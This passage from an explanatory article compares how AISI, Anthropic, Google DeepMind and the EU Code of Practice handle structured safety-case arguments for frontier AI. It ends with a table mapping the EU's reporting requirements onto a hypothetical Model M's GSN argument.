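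No equivalent expectation exists for frontier AI. AISI's 2024 plans for safety cases named GSN and CAE as possible methods, but AISI was unsure how much structure was appropriate. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the structure. It planned to publish sketches of arguments for companies and academics to build on, but did not require developers to submit any.

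Two developers had by then included such arguments in their policies. Anthropic's plans for more capable models mentioned "affirmative cases", and one of Google DeepMind's protection levels called for a safety case that a red team had tested. Neither policy required GSN. DeepMind has since published its scheming argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most models, though, developers publish system cards, which either connect test results to thresholds in prose or omit that reasoning.

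Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which come closer to Greenblatt's proposal. He wanted companies to remove only very dangerous information and trade secrets with little bearing on risk, and he wanted outsiders to say publicly whether the removals hid key evidence. METR did this when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Those redactions went further than Greenblatt would have allowed.

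The European Union comes closest to asking for a structured argument. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale. The report has to explain why the developer decided to go ahead. The code does not require GSN, but most of the explanation would fit into GSN elements:

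| What the developer must explain | Where it would go in Model M's argument |
|---|---|
| Why the risks are acceptable | The top goal and everything that supports it |
| What safety margins it has included | G5 and G13, about improvement during deployment |
| Under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold | Contexts C4 to C6, assumption A1 and any challenges |
| How it made the decision, and whether outsiders contributed | Outside the diagram, in the accompanying text |

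System cards often leave out the information requested in the third row. For Model M, this would include a fall in the price of computing, a deployment longer than six months and the arrival of better training data for amateur hackers. A developer with a goal structure could list these conditions by going through the structure's contexts and assumptions one at a time.
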